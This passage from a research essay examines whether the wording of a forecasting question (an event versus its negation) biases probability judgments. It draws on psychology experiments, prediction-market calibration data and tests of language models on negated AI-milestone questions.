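Errors of this size can cancel out in averages over many questions. The second group's average sum was 93% for these two patients together, and its average over all 16 patients was as close to 100% as the other group's. McKenzie therefore measured how far each student's sums were from 100% in either direction. The average distance was 39.0 points for students who had learned the illnesses separately and 16.7 for those who had learned them together. Random variation in answers also raises this measure, so the 16.7 need not reflect any effect of wording. But McKenzie's point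 applies to the older studies that reported complementarity from average sums, since positive gaps on some items could have cancelled negative gaps on others.

In his fourth experiment, he asked half of the 172 students how confident they were that a patient had puneria "rather than zymosis". This change in wording made answers much more coherent among students who had learned the illnesses separately, though still less coherent than among those who had learned them together, whose coherence did not change. Like Macchi and colleagues' .503, this result suggests that people can take the other outcome into account when a question reminds them of it.

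The neglect also affected decisions. In the first experiment, students could choose to treat a patient for the illness named in the question, knowing that failing to treat the right illness might be fatal. Of those who had learned the illnesses separately, 44% chose treatment when the patient had the symptoms of both illnesses, and none did when the patient had neither set of symptoms. The chance of the named illness was one in two in both cases, so the difference was unjustified.

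Either kind of learning could apply to AI forecasts, depending on the milestone. For someone who follows a leaderboard, a rise from 68% to 74.2% is evidence both for reaching 80% and against staying below it. That resembles learning two illnesses together, and it should keep the gap small. For a milestone such as AI systems doing most of a radiologist's work, the reasons for may come from test results and product demonstrations, and the reasons against from hospital rules and legal liability. A forecaster who has learned these separately could find plenty of support for whichever outcome a question names. Nobody seems to have tested this analogy on AI researchers.

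### Numbers and words

In ordinary scenarios, without McKenzie's training, the numerical probabilities people give to an event and its complement have a sum much closer to one. In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, Paul Windschitl asked 440 students to judge short stories, two of which had only two possible endings. In one of these, two politicians competed for an award. Half the students read a version in which both candidates looked strong, and half read one in which neither did. Some answered on a scale from 0% to 100%, and others chose phrases from "impossible" to "certain", which he scored from 0 to 10.

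| Story and response scale | Sum, weak evidence for both | Sum, strong evidence for both |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, numbers | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Politicians, phrases | 10.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Lawyer or engineer, numbers | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Lawyer or engineer, phrases | 11.3 points | 12.0 points |

The phrases have no agreed numerical meaning, so a total of 10 points does not show that someone was coherent. But if greater certainty about one candidate made people correspondingly less certain about the other, the total should be about the same for strong and weak candidates. Instead, it was higher for strong candidates, by 2.1 points for the politicians and 0.7 for the professions. The numerical sums also rose, by 0.06 and 0.05. These increases are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The phrases were clearly more sensitive than the numbers to candidate strength only in the story about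 politicians.

Of the students who answered in numbers, 79% gave pairs of ratings that summed to exactly 100%. They rated both outcomes of each story, so they could make the second number fit the first. Windschitl's explanation is that a percentage scale makes people consider the other outcome by reminding them that they have only 100 points to divide.

A betting experiment with 372 students supports this. The students read about Sally, who sounded like both a politician and a journalist, and Pat, who sounded like neither a librarian nor a schoolteacher, although each had to be one or the other. Some students chose between betting that Sally was a politician and betting that Pat was a teacher. Others chose between the opposite bets, that Sally was a journalist or that Pat was a librarian. Anyone who would bet on Sally in the first pair should bet on Pat in the second, so across both pairs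 there should be as many bets on Sally as on Pat.

Asking students for probabilities before they bet changed how they thought about the bet. Of those who bet first, 70% bet on Sally, compared with 58% of those who first gave probabilities for all four statements. Among students whose probabilities summed to exactly 100% for both people, the figures were 64% and 50%.

A forecaster who enters a single percentage gets only part of that help, because she sees a 100-point scale but is not asked to assign the remaining points. A survey that shows each expert only one polarity would therefore probably produce less consistent answers than Windschitl's 0.99 and 1.05 suggest.

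### Random error

Other psychologists think that many apparent biases come from errors in otherwise sound reasoning. In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher present a model in which a person estimates the probability of an event A by drawing cases from memory and counting those in which A happened. For a future event, she imagines possible futures and counts those in which it happens. For each case, there is some probability d, below one half, that she mistakes A for not A, or the reverse.

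If the true share of A cases is P, she counts a case as A in two ways. It can be a case of A that she reads correctly, with probability (1 − d)P, or a case of not A that she misreads, with probability d(1 − P). The expected estimate is the total:

E[estimate of A] = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

Errors pull estimates towards one half. If P is 0.90 and d is 0.10, the expected estimate is 0.82. For the negation, which has a share of 1 − P, it is (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d, or 0.18 with the same numbers. Adding the two gives

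(1 − 2d)P + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d = (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1

The noise model therefore predicts an average polarity gap of zero, whatever the error rate. The two estimates in an individual pair may still not sum to one. If a person imagines only ten futures for each question and the expected estimate is one half, the sums will vary around one with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

The same arithmetic gives an expected sum of 1 + (n − 2)d for n exclusive options, so noise alone produces sums above one when there are three or more. Reaching the physicians' 1.64 for four outcomes would require an error rate of 0.32. Doctors seem unlikely to misread nearly a third of the cases they remember, so noise probably explains only part of that result.

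Costello and colleagues tested the noise model in four experiments against a rival based on the mathematics of quantum theory. Probability theory requires expressions such as "A and B" plus "A without B" minus "A" to equal zero. The noise model predicts that people's estimates will give a positive average, and they did. The experiments are good evidence that noise affects probability judgments, but weaker evidence about polarity, because other accounts also predict that estimates for an event and its complement will sum to one.

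The model assigns a higher error rate to events joined by "and" or "or". "Any model reaches 80%" is an "or" over AI models, and "every model stays below 80%" is an "and". If forecasters treat them as combinations, both get the higher error rate and the two estimates still sum to one. If only the negation were harder to process, the sum would be 1 + (d′ − d)(2P − 1), where d′ is the negation's error rate. The sum would then be above one for a likely milestone and below one for an unlikely one.

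Errors that depend on the question's wording are more serious because they can stop the expected estimates for an event and its complement from summing to 1. Suppose a forecaster counts a case against the outcome named in the question as a case for it with probability u, and makes the opposite mistake with probability v. The two expected estimates then sum to 1 + u − v. If u is 0.15 and v is 0.05, they sum to 1.10, so the polarity gap is 0.10.

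Memory gives some reason to expect such lopsided errors. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a later paper that explains how people judge probabilities from mental samples, draws on a well-known finding that people wrongly judge a word more likely to begin with "k" than to have "k" as its third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. If the words "at least 80%" make a successful model easier to imagine, a forecaster's sample will contain too many successes. Explaining the judgments about McKenzie's patient with every symptom also requires something like this. Each illness had a 50% chance, so the symmetrical noise model predicts judgments of 0.50, but students who had learned the illnesses separately gave each one about 0.80.

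### The pull towards equal shares

People who know little about a set of options often spread probability evenly across them. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* gives a version of support theory that can describe this. Each option has a perceived strength, and its support is that strength raised to a power k, an index of how sensitive the person is to the evidence. For two options the odds are

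P(A) / P(B) = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

If the evidence for A seems four times as strong as the evidence for its complement, k = 1 gives A a probability of 0.80. With k = 0.5, the odds fall to two to one and the probability to 0.67. With k = 0, every option gets the same probability, whatever the evidence. In a yes/no question, lowering k moves the probabilities of both answers towards 50%, but they still sum to one.

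With a list of options, the pull toward equal probabilities lets the question writer influence forecasts in a different way, through the choice of options. Suppose a survey asks about the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2027 and offers five bands: below 75%, 75–79%, 80–84%, 85–89%, and 90% or more. A respondent with no view gives each band a probability of 20%, so the three bands at or above 80% get 60% in total. If the bands were below 65%, 65–69%, 70–74%, 75–79%, and 80% or more, the same respondent would give that outcome only 20%. Her answers sum to 100% in both surveys, so checking either one for coherence would reveal no error.

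### Real future events

Most of this research used general-knowledge facts, invented patients or short stories, but a few studies asked about future events. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics and Biases* describes a test in which people estimate their chance of having a car accident and, separately, their chance of being accident free, over the next year and the next five years. A pair of estimates earns a point if it adds up to 100%. Sums of 101% and 160% both earn no point, and the scoring doesn't record whether a sum was too high or too low, so the total scores can't show a polarity effect.

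David Mandel's work on judgments about a terrorist attack is closer to a public forecasting question. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* cites his 2005 research as finding that an event's valence, or direction, changes people's estimates of its probability. An attack and the absence of an attack differ in how frightening they are as well as in polarity. AI milestones also vary in how frightening they are. A system that scores 80% on an exam alarms few people, but one that can help make a biological weapon is more frightening, so a gap between people's estimates for that event and for its complement could come from fear.

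The life-expectancy experiments remain the most direct evidence on a real future event. In them, the probabilities people gave for surviving and for dying added up to more than one. People can easily think of reasons they might survive and reasons they might die, so neglecting the complement would produce this result, but so would acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

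### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when a forecaster knows little.

| Account | Sum when evidence is thin | Sum when evidence is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Above one | Above one |
| Support theory, with the same support under both wordings | One | One |
| Random error, equally likely in both directions | One | One |
| Pull towards equal shares, two options | One | One |
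| Neglect of the complement | Below one | Above one |

"Thin" and "plentiful" describe the evidence for both outcomes. If the evidence is strong for one outcome and weak for the other, neglecting the complement raises the probability people give the first and lowers the probability they give the second, so the two can sum to nearly one.

The existing results don't settle which explanation is right. Macchi and colleagues' students knew little about the quantities and gave sums below one, as neglect of the complement predicts. Hill and Roberts's respondents also knew little about the obscure job and growth figures they judged, yet their sums were above one in most of the surveys. One possible reason is that Hill and Roberts presented statements and asked how likely they were to be true. People may assume that someone had grounds for making a statement, but a question about which of two quantities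 is larger gives them no reason to assume this. A milestone question that begins "Will any model ..." is not a statement either, so answers to it may be more like the answers to Macchi and colleagues' questions.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI benchmarks, so applying the table to them is an inference. A hypothetical example is a little-known test of reading handwritten land registers, on which only two models have published scores. A forecaster who is asked whether any model will reach 80% by the end of 2027 finds few reasons to think so and gives 0.40. When asked whether every model will stay below 80% until then, she finds few reasons for that either and gives 0.45. The answers sum to 0.85, so the gap is −0.15. If acquiescence were the main influence, she might give 0.55 to each question, and the answers would sum to more than one.

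Humanity's Last Exam is famous, and a forecaster can find reasons for either outcome. The record score is already close to 80%, but the unsolved questions may be the hardest, and developers may lose interest in the exam. If she neglects the complement, she could give 0.75 to "reaches 80%" and 0.35 to "stays below 80%", which sum to 1.10, a gap of 0.10. Acquiescence could produce the same two numbers. A forecaster who follows the leaderboard closely might show no gap, because she learns about both outcomes from each new score. A split ballot on the land-register test would therefore do more to separate acquiescence from neglect than one on Humanity's Last Exam.

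## What calibration data can and cannot show about polarity

Without a split ballot on AI milestones, we can turn next to forecasts on questions that have already resolved. If forecasters tend to favour whatever outcome a question names, their forecasts should be too high compared with the Yes rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes. Forecasts often are too high, but other errors have the same effect.

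### Forecasts above the Yes rate

Suppose a panel answers 100 questions about AI with an average probability of 50%, and 40 resolve Yes. The panel may lean towards Yes, it may have expected faster progress than happened, or it may have been unlucky. If every question had a 50% chance and the questions were independent, the number of Yes resolutions would have a standard deviation of 5. The variation is usually larger for AI questions because they are related, and one strong model can settle a dozen of them in a week.

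Calibration data also depend on the choice of questions, because writers like to ask about striking events, most of which don't happen. A forecaster who recognised how unlikely these events were wouldn't overestimate their chances, but one who pulls her answers towards 50% would. If the correct probabilities average 40% and she moves each one halfway to 50%, her forecasts average 45%, five points above the expected Yes rate. If the writer had negated every question, her forecasts would average 55% against an expected Yes rate of 60%, five points too low. A lean towards Yes would make her forecasts too high in both cases.

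The way an exchange lists its questions can also fix the Yes rate in advance. If four actors compete for an award and each gets a separate "Will she win?" question, exactly one in four resolves Yes, however well traders forecast. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) counted an average of 3.7 questions per event on Kalshi, an American prediction market, though some events allowed several winners.

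Two other analyses compare Yes prices with outcomes. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from Manifold, where people bet with play money. It compares 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures ("Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?") with markets about external events. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million Kalshi trades to compare markets about a named person or company, such as one on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, with markets about the economy and asset prices.

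| Markets | Yes rate | Yes price too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, external events | 41.9% | 0.9 points |
| Manifold, the question writer's own future | 45.0% | 4.4 points |
| Kalshi, economy and asset prices | 39.1% | 0.2 points |
| Kalshi, named person or company | 32.5% | 4.5 points |

All four Yes rates are below half, but the prices in two of the four groups were almost right, so a low Yes rate is poor evidence of a lean. An average forecast above 50%, which researchers have found in a crowd of language models, is also poor evidence of one.

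The error sizes are only roughly comparable between the exchanges. Chen and colleagues used each market's final price, while Bartlett and O'Hara averaged prices over the first 80% of trading. The Kalshi Yes rates also give more weight to heavily traded markets.

### Separating a lean from a misjudgement

A little algebra shows why forecasts on one polarity can't isolate the lean. Let p be the correct probability that AI reaches a milestone. Let m be the forecaster's error about AI progress, which is positive if she expects too much of it. Let b be her lean towards whatever the question asks about. Then

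F(A) = p + m + b

F(not A) = 1 − p − m + b

The error about progress changes sign because someone who expects too much progress gives too low a probability to its absence. The lean keeps its sign because it follows the question. Adding the two forecasts and subtracting one gives the polarity gap:

g = (p + m + b) + (1 − p − m + b) − 1 = 2b

To combine the two answers into one estimate, convert the negated forecast into a probability for A and take the average:

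½[F(A) + 1 − F(not A)] = ½[(p + m + b) + (p + m − b)] = p + m

Asking a question in both its positive and negative forms removes the bias toward answering yes or no, but it does not correct a forecaster's misjudgment of AI progress.

A record made up only of questions like "Will AI reach ...?" can be used to estimate only the sum m + b. If forecasts on such questions are 6 points too high on average, the cause could be a lean toward yes (b), too much optimism about AI (m), or both. If forecasts on comparable questions of the opposite polarity are 2 points too low, then m + b = 6 and b − m = −2, so b is 2 points and m is 4. This calculation works only if the two sets of questions are comparable, which is most likely if the wording of each question is chosen at random.

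The algebra depends on the assumption that the lean is equally strong under both wordings, as Hill and Roberts assumed about acquiescence. If the lean were instead 8 points for "reaches 80%" and 2 points for "stays below 80%", the gap would still be 0.10, but the balanced estimate would be too high by 3 points, half the difference between the two leans. The lean can also be negative, as it would be for a forecaster who neglects the complement when evidence is thin.

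Shrinkage towards 50% leaves the gap at zero because it moves both forecasts by the same amount in opposite directions. If the correct probability of a milestone is 0.90 and a forecaster moves it halfway to 50%, she gives 0.70 to the milestone and 0.30 to its absence. Both forecasts are off by 20 percentage points, but they still sum to 1, so a coherence check doesn't detect the error. Averaging the milestone probabilities implied by the two wordings doesn't correct it either, since both are 0.70.

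### When balancing makes a forecast worse

Removing the lean can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose the correct probability is 0.50, the forecaster underestimates progress by 15 points, and she leans 5 points towards whatever is asked. Then p = 0.50, m = −0.15 and b = 0.05, so

F(A) = 0.50 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40

F(not A) = 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70

| Estimate of the chance of A | Value | Error | Expected Brier score |
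|---|---|---|---|
| From the event question alone | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.2600 |
| From the negated question alone | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.2900 |
| From both, balanced | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.2725 |

The event question is the most accurate because its lean towards Yes partly cancels her pessimism about AI. With m at −0.15, any lean between 0 and 30 points would make the event question more accurate than the balanced estimate.

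A survey organisation doesn't know m in advance, so this isn't a good reason to ask only about events. If the forecaster overestimated progress by 15 points instead, she would give 0.70 to the event and 0.40 to its negation. The balanced estimate would be 0.65, closer to the truth than the event question's 0.70. If the two cases are equally likely, the average squared error is m² + b² for the event question and m² for the balanced estimate. Balancing then improves the expected Brier score by b², here 0.0025, a small gain that doesn't require guessing whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI progress.

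### Flipping forecasts to one side of 50%

Calibration curves could still help if errors differed above and below 50%. A lean towards Yes makes forecasts too high on both sides. Shrinkage towards 50% makes them too high below 50% and too low above it, and overconfidence does the opposite.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published a record of its staff's forecasts about their own grants, such as whether a grantee would hire staff by a certain date. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports 743 scored predictions, close to half of which resolved Yes, with a Brier score of 0.217. Events that staff gave a 0–10% chance (6% on average) happened 12% of the time. Events given more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. This pattern, with forecasts too low for events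 judged unlikely and too high for those judged very likely, suggests overconfidence rather than a lean towards Yes.

In a comment on the article, Charles Dillon pointed out that the errors might not be symmetric if staff usually phrased predictions in one direction. If they often asked "will [event] happen", optimism could raise their forecasts in general. In reply to a related suggestion, Prieto said that staff did record whether a prediction concerned a good or a bad outcome, but only 2% concerned bad ones. If the scored predictions had the same share, about 15 of the 743 concerned bad outcomes, far too few for a useful comparison. A prediction of a bad outcome also need not be negated, as in "The grantee will lose its director."

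In April 2023 another commenter, Diego Oliveira, proposed flipping questions so that every forecast falls between 50% and 100%. He had been doing this for five months and had 1,005 resolved predictions. Instead of giving X a 20% chance, he would give "not X" an 80% chance, if necessary by putting "It's not the case that" in front of the prediction. This roughly doubles the number of forecasts at each level of confidence, so a forecaster can measure her calibration more precisely with the same number of questions.

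Prieto agreed that the two forms are mathematically the same but was "not so sure that's true cognitively". He had sometimes seen calibration curves that looked fine above 50% but were too high below it, though he cautioned that this was a handful of anecdotes. Oliveira answered that an asymmetry strengthened the case for staying in the half of the scale where a forecaster does better.

A combination of shrinkage and a lean would produce the curve that Prieto described. For example, a forecaster might move every probability a fifth of the way to 50% and then add 5 points for whatever outcome the question asks about. If the correct probability is 75%, shrinkage lowers her forecast to 70% and the lean brings it back to 75%. If the correct probability is 25%, shrinkage raises her forecast to 30% and the lean raises it to 35%, which is 10 points too high.

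Flipping the question helps her only if she considers "not X" afresh, in which case she gives its correct probability, 0.75. If she first judges X at 0.35 and then subtracts from one, she reports 0.65 for "not X" and is still 10 points out. The proposal therefore improves her judgement only if the flipped wording changes how she thinks about the question, a possibility Oliveira set aside when he saw no relevant difference between the two forms.

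Flipping by subtraction can also hide a lean from the person who has it. Suppose a forecaster's only fault is a 5-point lean towards Yes. She gives 70% to 100 events, of which 65 happen, and 30% to another 100, of which 25 happen. Her original record shows that her forecasts are too high at both levels. If she flips the lower group, she has 100 forecasts of 70% that an event will not happen, and 75 of these are right. In total, 140 of her 200 forecasts at 70% are now right, so she appears perfectly calibrated.

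A forecaster deciding which question to flip must also judge which outcome is more likely, and people don't always base that judgment on their own probabilities. Park, Windschitl and colleagues note in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* that researchers who use a 50–100% scale often assume that anyone less than 50% confident would have chosen the other answer. But they cite a study of oil exploration in which many experts predicted that a well would succeed while giving it less than a 30% chance.

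Researchers led people to prefer one contestant in a basketball game or an endurance race, showed them most of a close contest, and asked either who would win or who was more likely to win. People favoured their preferred contestant more strongly when asked who would win, even though both questions offered the same two answers. A forecaster who begins by asking herself "Will they reach 80% or not?" may therefore answer yes or no partly out of hope before she estimates a probability.

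### Yes and No prices in markets

Pooling Yes and No contracts can hide a bias toward Yes or No, just as flipping can. The main calibration curve in Bürgi and colleagues' study uses 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, half for Yes and half for No. Every Yes at 30 cents appears again as a No at 70 cents, so the curve can show that cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones more often, but it can't show whether Yes contracts are overpriced in general.

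Their regressions use only the Yes contracts. For a Yes price of P cents, the fitted average profit in cents, before fees, is

−1.736 + 0.034P

A Yes contract costs about 1.4 cents too much at 10 cents, almost exactly the right amount at 50 cents, and about 1.3 cents too little at 90 cents. The error is almost entirely shrinkage toward 50 cents, with hardly any lean toward Yes or No. But about two-thirds of the prices are at 10 cents or less or at 90 cents or more, so the estimate at 50 cents depends heavily on the fitted straight line being the right shape.

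The result varies with the subject. For entertainment contracts the fitted line is −2.809 + 0.020P, so Yes is too expensive at every price, for example by 1.8 cents when the price is 50 cents. Yes is also about 0.9 cents too expensive at that price in contests where only one of several contracts can win. There is reason to expect this, because in earlier experiments with three or more options, people's probabilities usually added up to more than one.

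Bartlett and O'Hara found that Yes was overpriced by much more in markets about named people and companies. It was overpriced in every ten-cent band, most of all in the middle. Contracts priced in the forties settled Yes 37% of the time, 8.6 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Traders who accepted an existing offer bought Yes on 60.9% of the volume, although only 32.5% of it settled Yes.

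A lean towards Yes would produce an excess at every price. But nearly all such questions ask whether somebody will do something noteworthy, and traders may overestimate how often people do. To tell the two explanations apart, an exchange would have to list some markets with the wording reversed, for example "Will Jeff Bezos stay away from the Super Bowl?"

Prices in the markets on the economy and asset prices were only 0.2 points too high, which counts against a strong general lean toward Yes. These markets include questions such as whether a share index will close above some level, and traders who accepted offers bought Yes on 56.3% of the volume in these markets too. Well-informed traders may have corrected a lean, or there may have been very little to correct. A question about a benchmark score is similar because it also resolves on a number, but its outcome depends on a few companies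 whose staff know more than the public.

The Yes and No prices within one market can't serve as two independent forecasts. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi market in May 2025 on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3%. A buyer could get Yes for 32 cents and No for 72 cents, a total of $1.04. The extra 4 cents is the cost of trading immediately, not a polarity gap of 0.04. The best bid for Yes was 28 cents, and someone who buys both sides at the asking price pays the full difference between bid and ask. Traders who profit from mismatched prices also keep the total close to $1, whether or not people lean towards Yes when they first read the question.

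Manifold offers a better comparison because some users ask about outcomes they don't want for themselves, such as a relapse or an illness. A lean towards Yes should raise the price of Yes for both wanted and unwanted outcomes, whereas optimism on the person's behalf should raise it for wanted outcomes and lower it for unwanted ones. Chen and colleagues found that Yes was overpriced by 4.4 points across the markets on people's own futures, but not in those that named an unwanted outcome.

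Neither explanation fits perfectly alone. If the error for unwanted outcomes was exactly zero, then m + b = 4.4 for wanted outcomes and b − m = 0 for unwanted ones, so optimism and the lean would contribute 2.2 points each. This calculation is rough because the 4.4 points cover both kinds of market, the error for unwanted outcomes could be somewhat negative, and a relapse differs from a trip to the gym in other ways besides being unwanted. The error of 0.9 points for external events also suggests that any general lean on Manifold is smaller than 2.2 points, unless pessimism about those events offset part of it.

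The timing is evidence against the idea that people simply accept the question's wording when they first see it. About 95% of the personal markets opened at the default price of 50%, and the excess appeared only after that, within a day of trading. Chen and colleagues found that other traders quickly sold external markets down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but barely moved the personal ones, perhaps because they had no obvious rate to use for a stranger's thesis. A correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, mainly because prices were poor at distinguishing people who would succeed from those who wouldn't.

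Results from Polymarket, another large exchange, depend heavily on how the analyst weights them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined about 588 million trades made up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, although the margin of error included zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when each contract counted equally, but the purchases gained 4.1 cents when the researchers grouped related contracts by event and counted each event equally. The pattern for technology contracts also depended on the weighting.

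This matters for AI because exchanges often list one milestone as a series of thresholds. Ten contracts on whether the best score will pass 50%, 55%, 60% and so on all depend on one number, so a strong new model can settle most of them at once. Counting them as ten tests of calibration exaggerates the evidence. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a smaller analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that 96.5% of markets priced at around 70% resolved Yes, which means prices in that band leaned towards No. The band held only 29 markets, and the analysis warns that the result could be noise.

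### How forecasts of AI benchmarks have turned out

Forecasts about AI have often underestimated progress, the opposite of what a lean towards progress would produce. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects), and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages).

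In the same article, the institute calls the panel's median forecasts low but reports that the panelists disagreed substantially. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a top score of at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

Numeric forecasts are better for measuring how far a panel misjudges AI progress than for measuring the effect of polarity, because a question such as "What will the highest score be?" has no Yes or No answer. Suppose a panel expects a top score of 78% on Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2027, and the score turns out to be 90%. The panel has underestimated progress by 12 percentage points, and a pull towards Yes or No cannot explain the error. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute also collected the panel's numeric forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure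 of how long a task AI systems can complete, but the forecasts for the end of 2026 have yet to resolve.

Forecasters don't always underestimate, either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. One participant reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. The error m therefore seems to vary with the subject and the year, so nobody can estimate it once and subtract it from every later forecast.

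If forecasters also give too low a probability to questions of the form "Will AI reach ...?", the only firm conclusion is that m + b is below zero. Suppose their forecasts are 10 points too low on average. Three quite different forecasters could have produced that result:

| Lean towards what is asked (b) | Error about progress (m) | Average error on event questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −15 points | −10 points |
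| 0 | −10 points | −10 points |
| −5 points | −5 points | −10 points |

Underestimation therefore rules out only a lean towards Yes large enough to outweigh the pessimism. If the lean is 5 points, as in the top row, the experts' real expectations about AI are even further from the truth than their published probabilities, and asking both questions would make their combined forecast look worse.

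## Language models asked a question and its negation

Researchers can ask a language model a question in one session and its negation in another, so that the model has no record of its first answer when it gives the second. People asked both versions may make their second answer fit the first. A split ballot avoids this problem only by asking different people, whereas a model can supply both probabilities itself, and thousands of pairs cost little to run. Models therefore provide the most direct measurements of the polarity gap, although their gaps may differ from those of a human panel.

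### Twelve models and 31 questions

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that language models lean towards Yes, but they asked only one side of each question. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, they put 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The tournament ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and covered subjects such as interest rates, literary prizes and conflict in the Middle East. They asked each model each question three times and, after some refusals and technical failures, had 1,007 forecasts. The mean forecast was 57.35%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes. They suggested that the models might have something like human acquiescence.

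This is weak evidence of acquiescence, because a mean above the Yes rate can have several other causes, including bad luck. If each question independently had a 57% chance of resolving Yes, the expected number of Yes resolutions would be about 18 out of 31, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The actual number, 14, is only 1.4 standard deviations below that.

The researchers never asked the negated questions, whose answers would have helped explain the mean of 57%. If the models had given the negations a mean of about 43%, the gap would have been zero, and the 57% would have reflected what the models expected of those particular events. If the mean for the negations had also been 57%, the gap would have been about 0.15.

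The published significance test also seems to contain an error. Schoenegger and colleagues report that the mean was significantly above 50%, with a t statistic of 86.20. This statistic is the distance between the mean and the comparison value, divided by the standard error. With their standard deviation of 20.93, the standard error is 20.93/√1007, or 0.66, which gives

(57.35 − 50) / 0.66 ≈ 11.1

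(57.35 − 0) / 0.66 ≈ 87

The reported figure is close to the second result, so they probably tested the mean against zero by mistake.

Even a t of 11.1 is too high, because it treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent. Twelve models that read the same question about interest rates share much of their information, and three answers from one model share nearly all of it. If all the forecasts on each question were identical, there would be only 31 independent observations, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and t would be about 2. The true value must lie between 2 and 11.1, but it can't be determined from the published averages.

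In a larger follow-up, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) also asked about only one polarity of each question. He collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 Manifold questions, turning each question into a statement, such as "The US government will shut down on Monday", and asking for the probability that it was true.

In his results, models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that had resolved before their training data ended, probably because the data sometimes included the outcome. A model trained on the outcome can give 0.98 to an event and 0.02 to its negation without forecasting. Tests on old questions could therefore understate the polarity gap for next year's milestones.

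### Negated forecasting questions

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran the first tests on real pairs, asking GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo one-sentence forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues report that these tests found the models inconsistent on simple checks such as negation. Their 2024 paper used longer questions with full resolution criteria.

The researchers took some questions from Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, using only events that happened after the models' training data ended. Most questions written from a news article would resolve Yes, since the article reports what happened, so a model changed some of the names and places to produce more questions that resolved No. GPT-4o then wrote the negation of each question, including its resolution criteria. A language model rejected pairs in which the second set of criteria was not a true negation of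 the first, to guard against loose negations like those Hill and Roberts had to discard. The researchers then asked for each forecast separately, on 200 pairs from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites and 52% on questions from the news, with a threshold of 0.01 for the arbitrage score V. Paleka and colleagues described o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models at the time.

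These rates are high, but o1-mini did about as badly on paraphrase checks, in which two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. It failed 56% and 53% of those checks. Most of the inconsistency under negation may therefore be general sensitivity to wording.

The running example shows how an effect of wording can be mistaken for an effect of polarity. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to "Will any model score at least 80%?", 0.66 to "Will the record reach 80% or more?" and 0.46 to "Will every model stay below 80%?" The polarity gap is 0.06 when the third question is paired with the first, and 0.12 when it is paired with the second. But the first two forecasts also differ by 0.06, although neither question is negated, so a gap of 0.06 on one pair would not be evidence of a polarity effect.

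The failure rates also can't show which way a model leans, because V is the same for gaps in opposite directions. The algebra is simplest when a forecaster gives the same probability q to an event and its negation. The gap is then g = 2q − 1, and the formula for V becomes

V = −log(4q(1 − q)) = −log(1 − g²)

Squaring g removes its sign, so forecasts of 0.55 and 0.55 get the same score as 0.45 and 0.45, although the first pair leans towards Yes and the second towards No. More generally, subtracting both forecasts from one doesn't change V, so 0.5 and 0.4 score the same as 0.5 and 0.6. The average V for o1-mini's negation pairs on the forecasting-site questions was 0.07, which is the score for two forecasts of 0.63 or two of 0.37. Two models could fail equally often, one because its pairs nearly always sum to more than one and the other because of random variation.

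### Consistency and accuracy

If consistent models were also accurate, negation checks could help identify good forecasters years before a milestone question resolves. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. On the forecasting-site questions, the correlation between negation violations and Brier scores was 0.60, meaning that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The relationship reversed on the news questions, where the correlation was −0.36. The researchers caution that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and a few unusual ones could account for either figure.

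Other checks predicted accuracy better than the negation check did. One compares the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score. This may be because a forecaster that knows nothing can always pass the negation check by answering 50% to every question. The same forecaster would fail the two-event check, which requires it to answer 25% when asked whether both events will happen.

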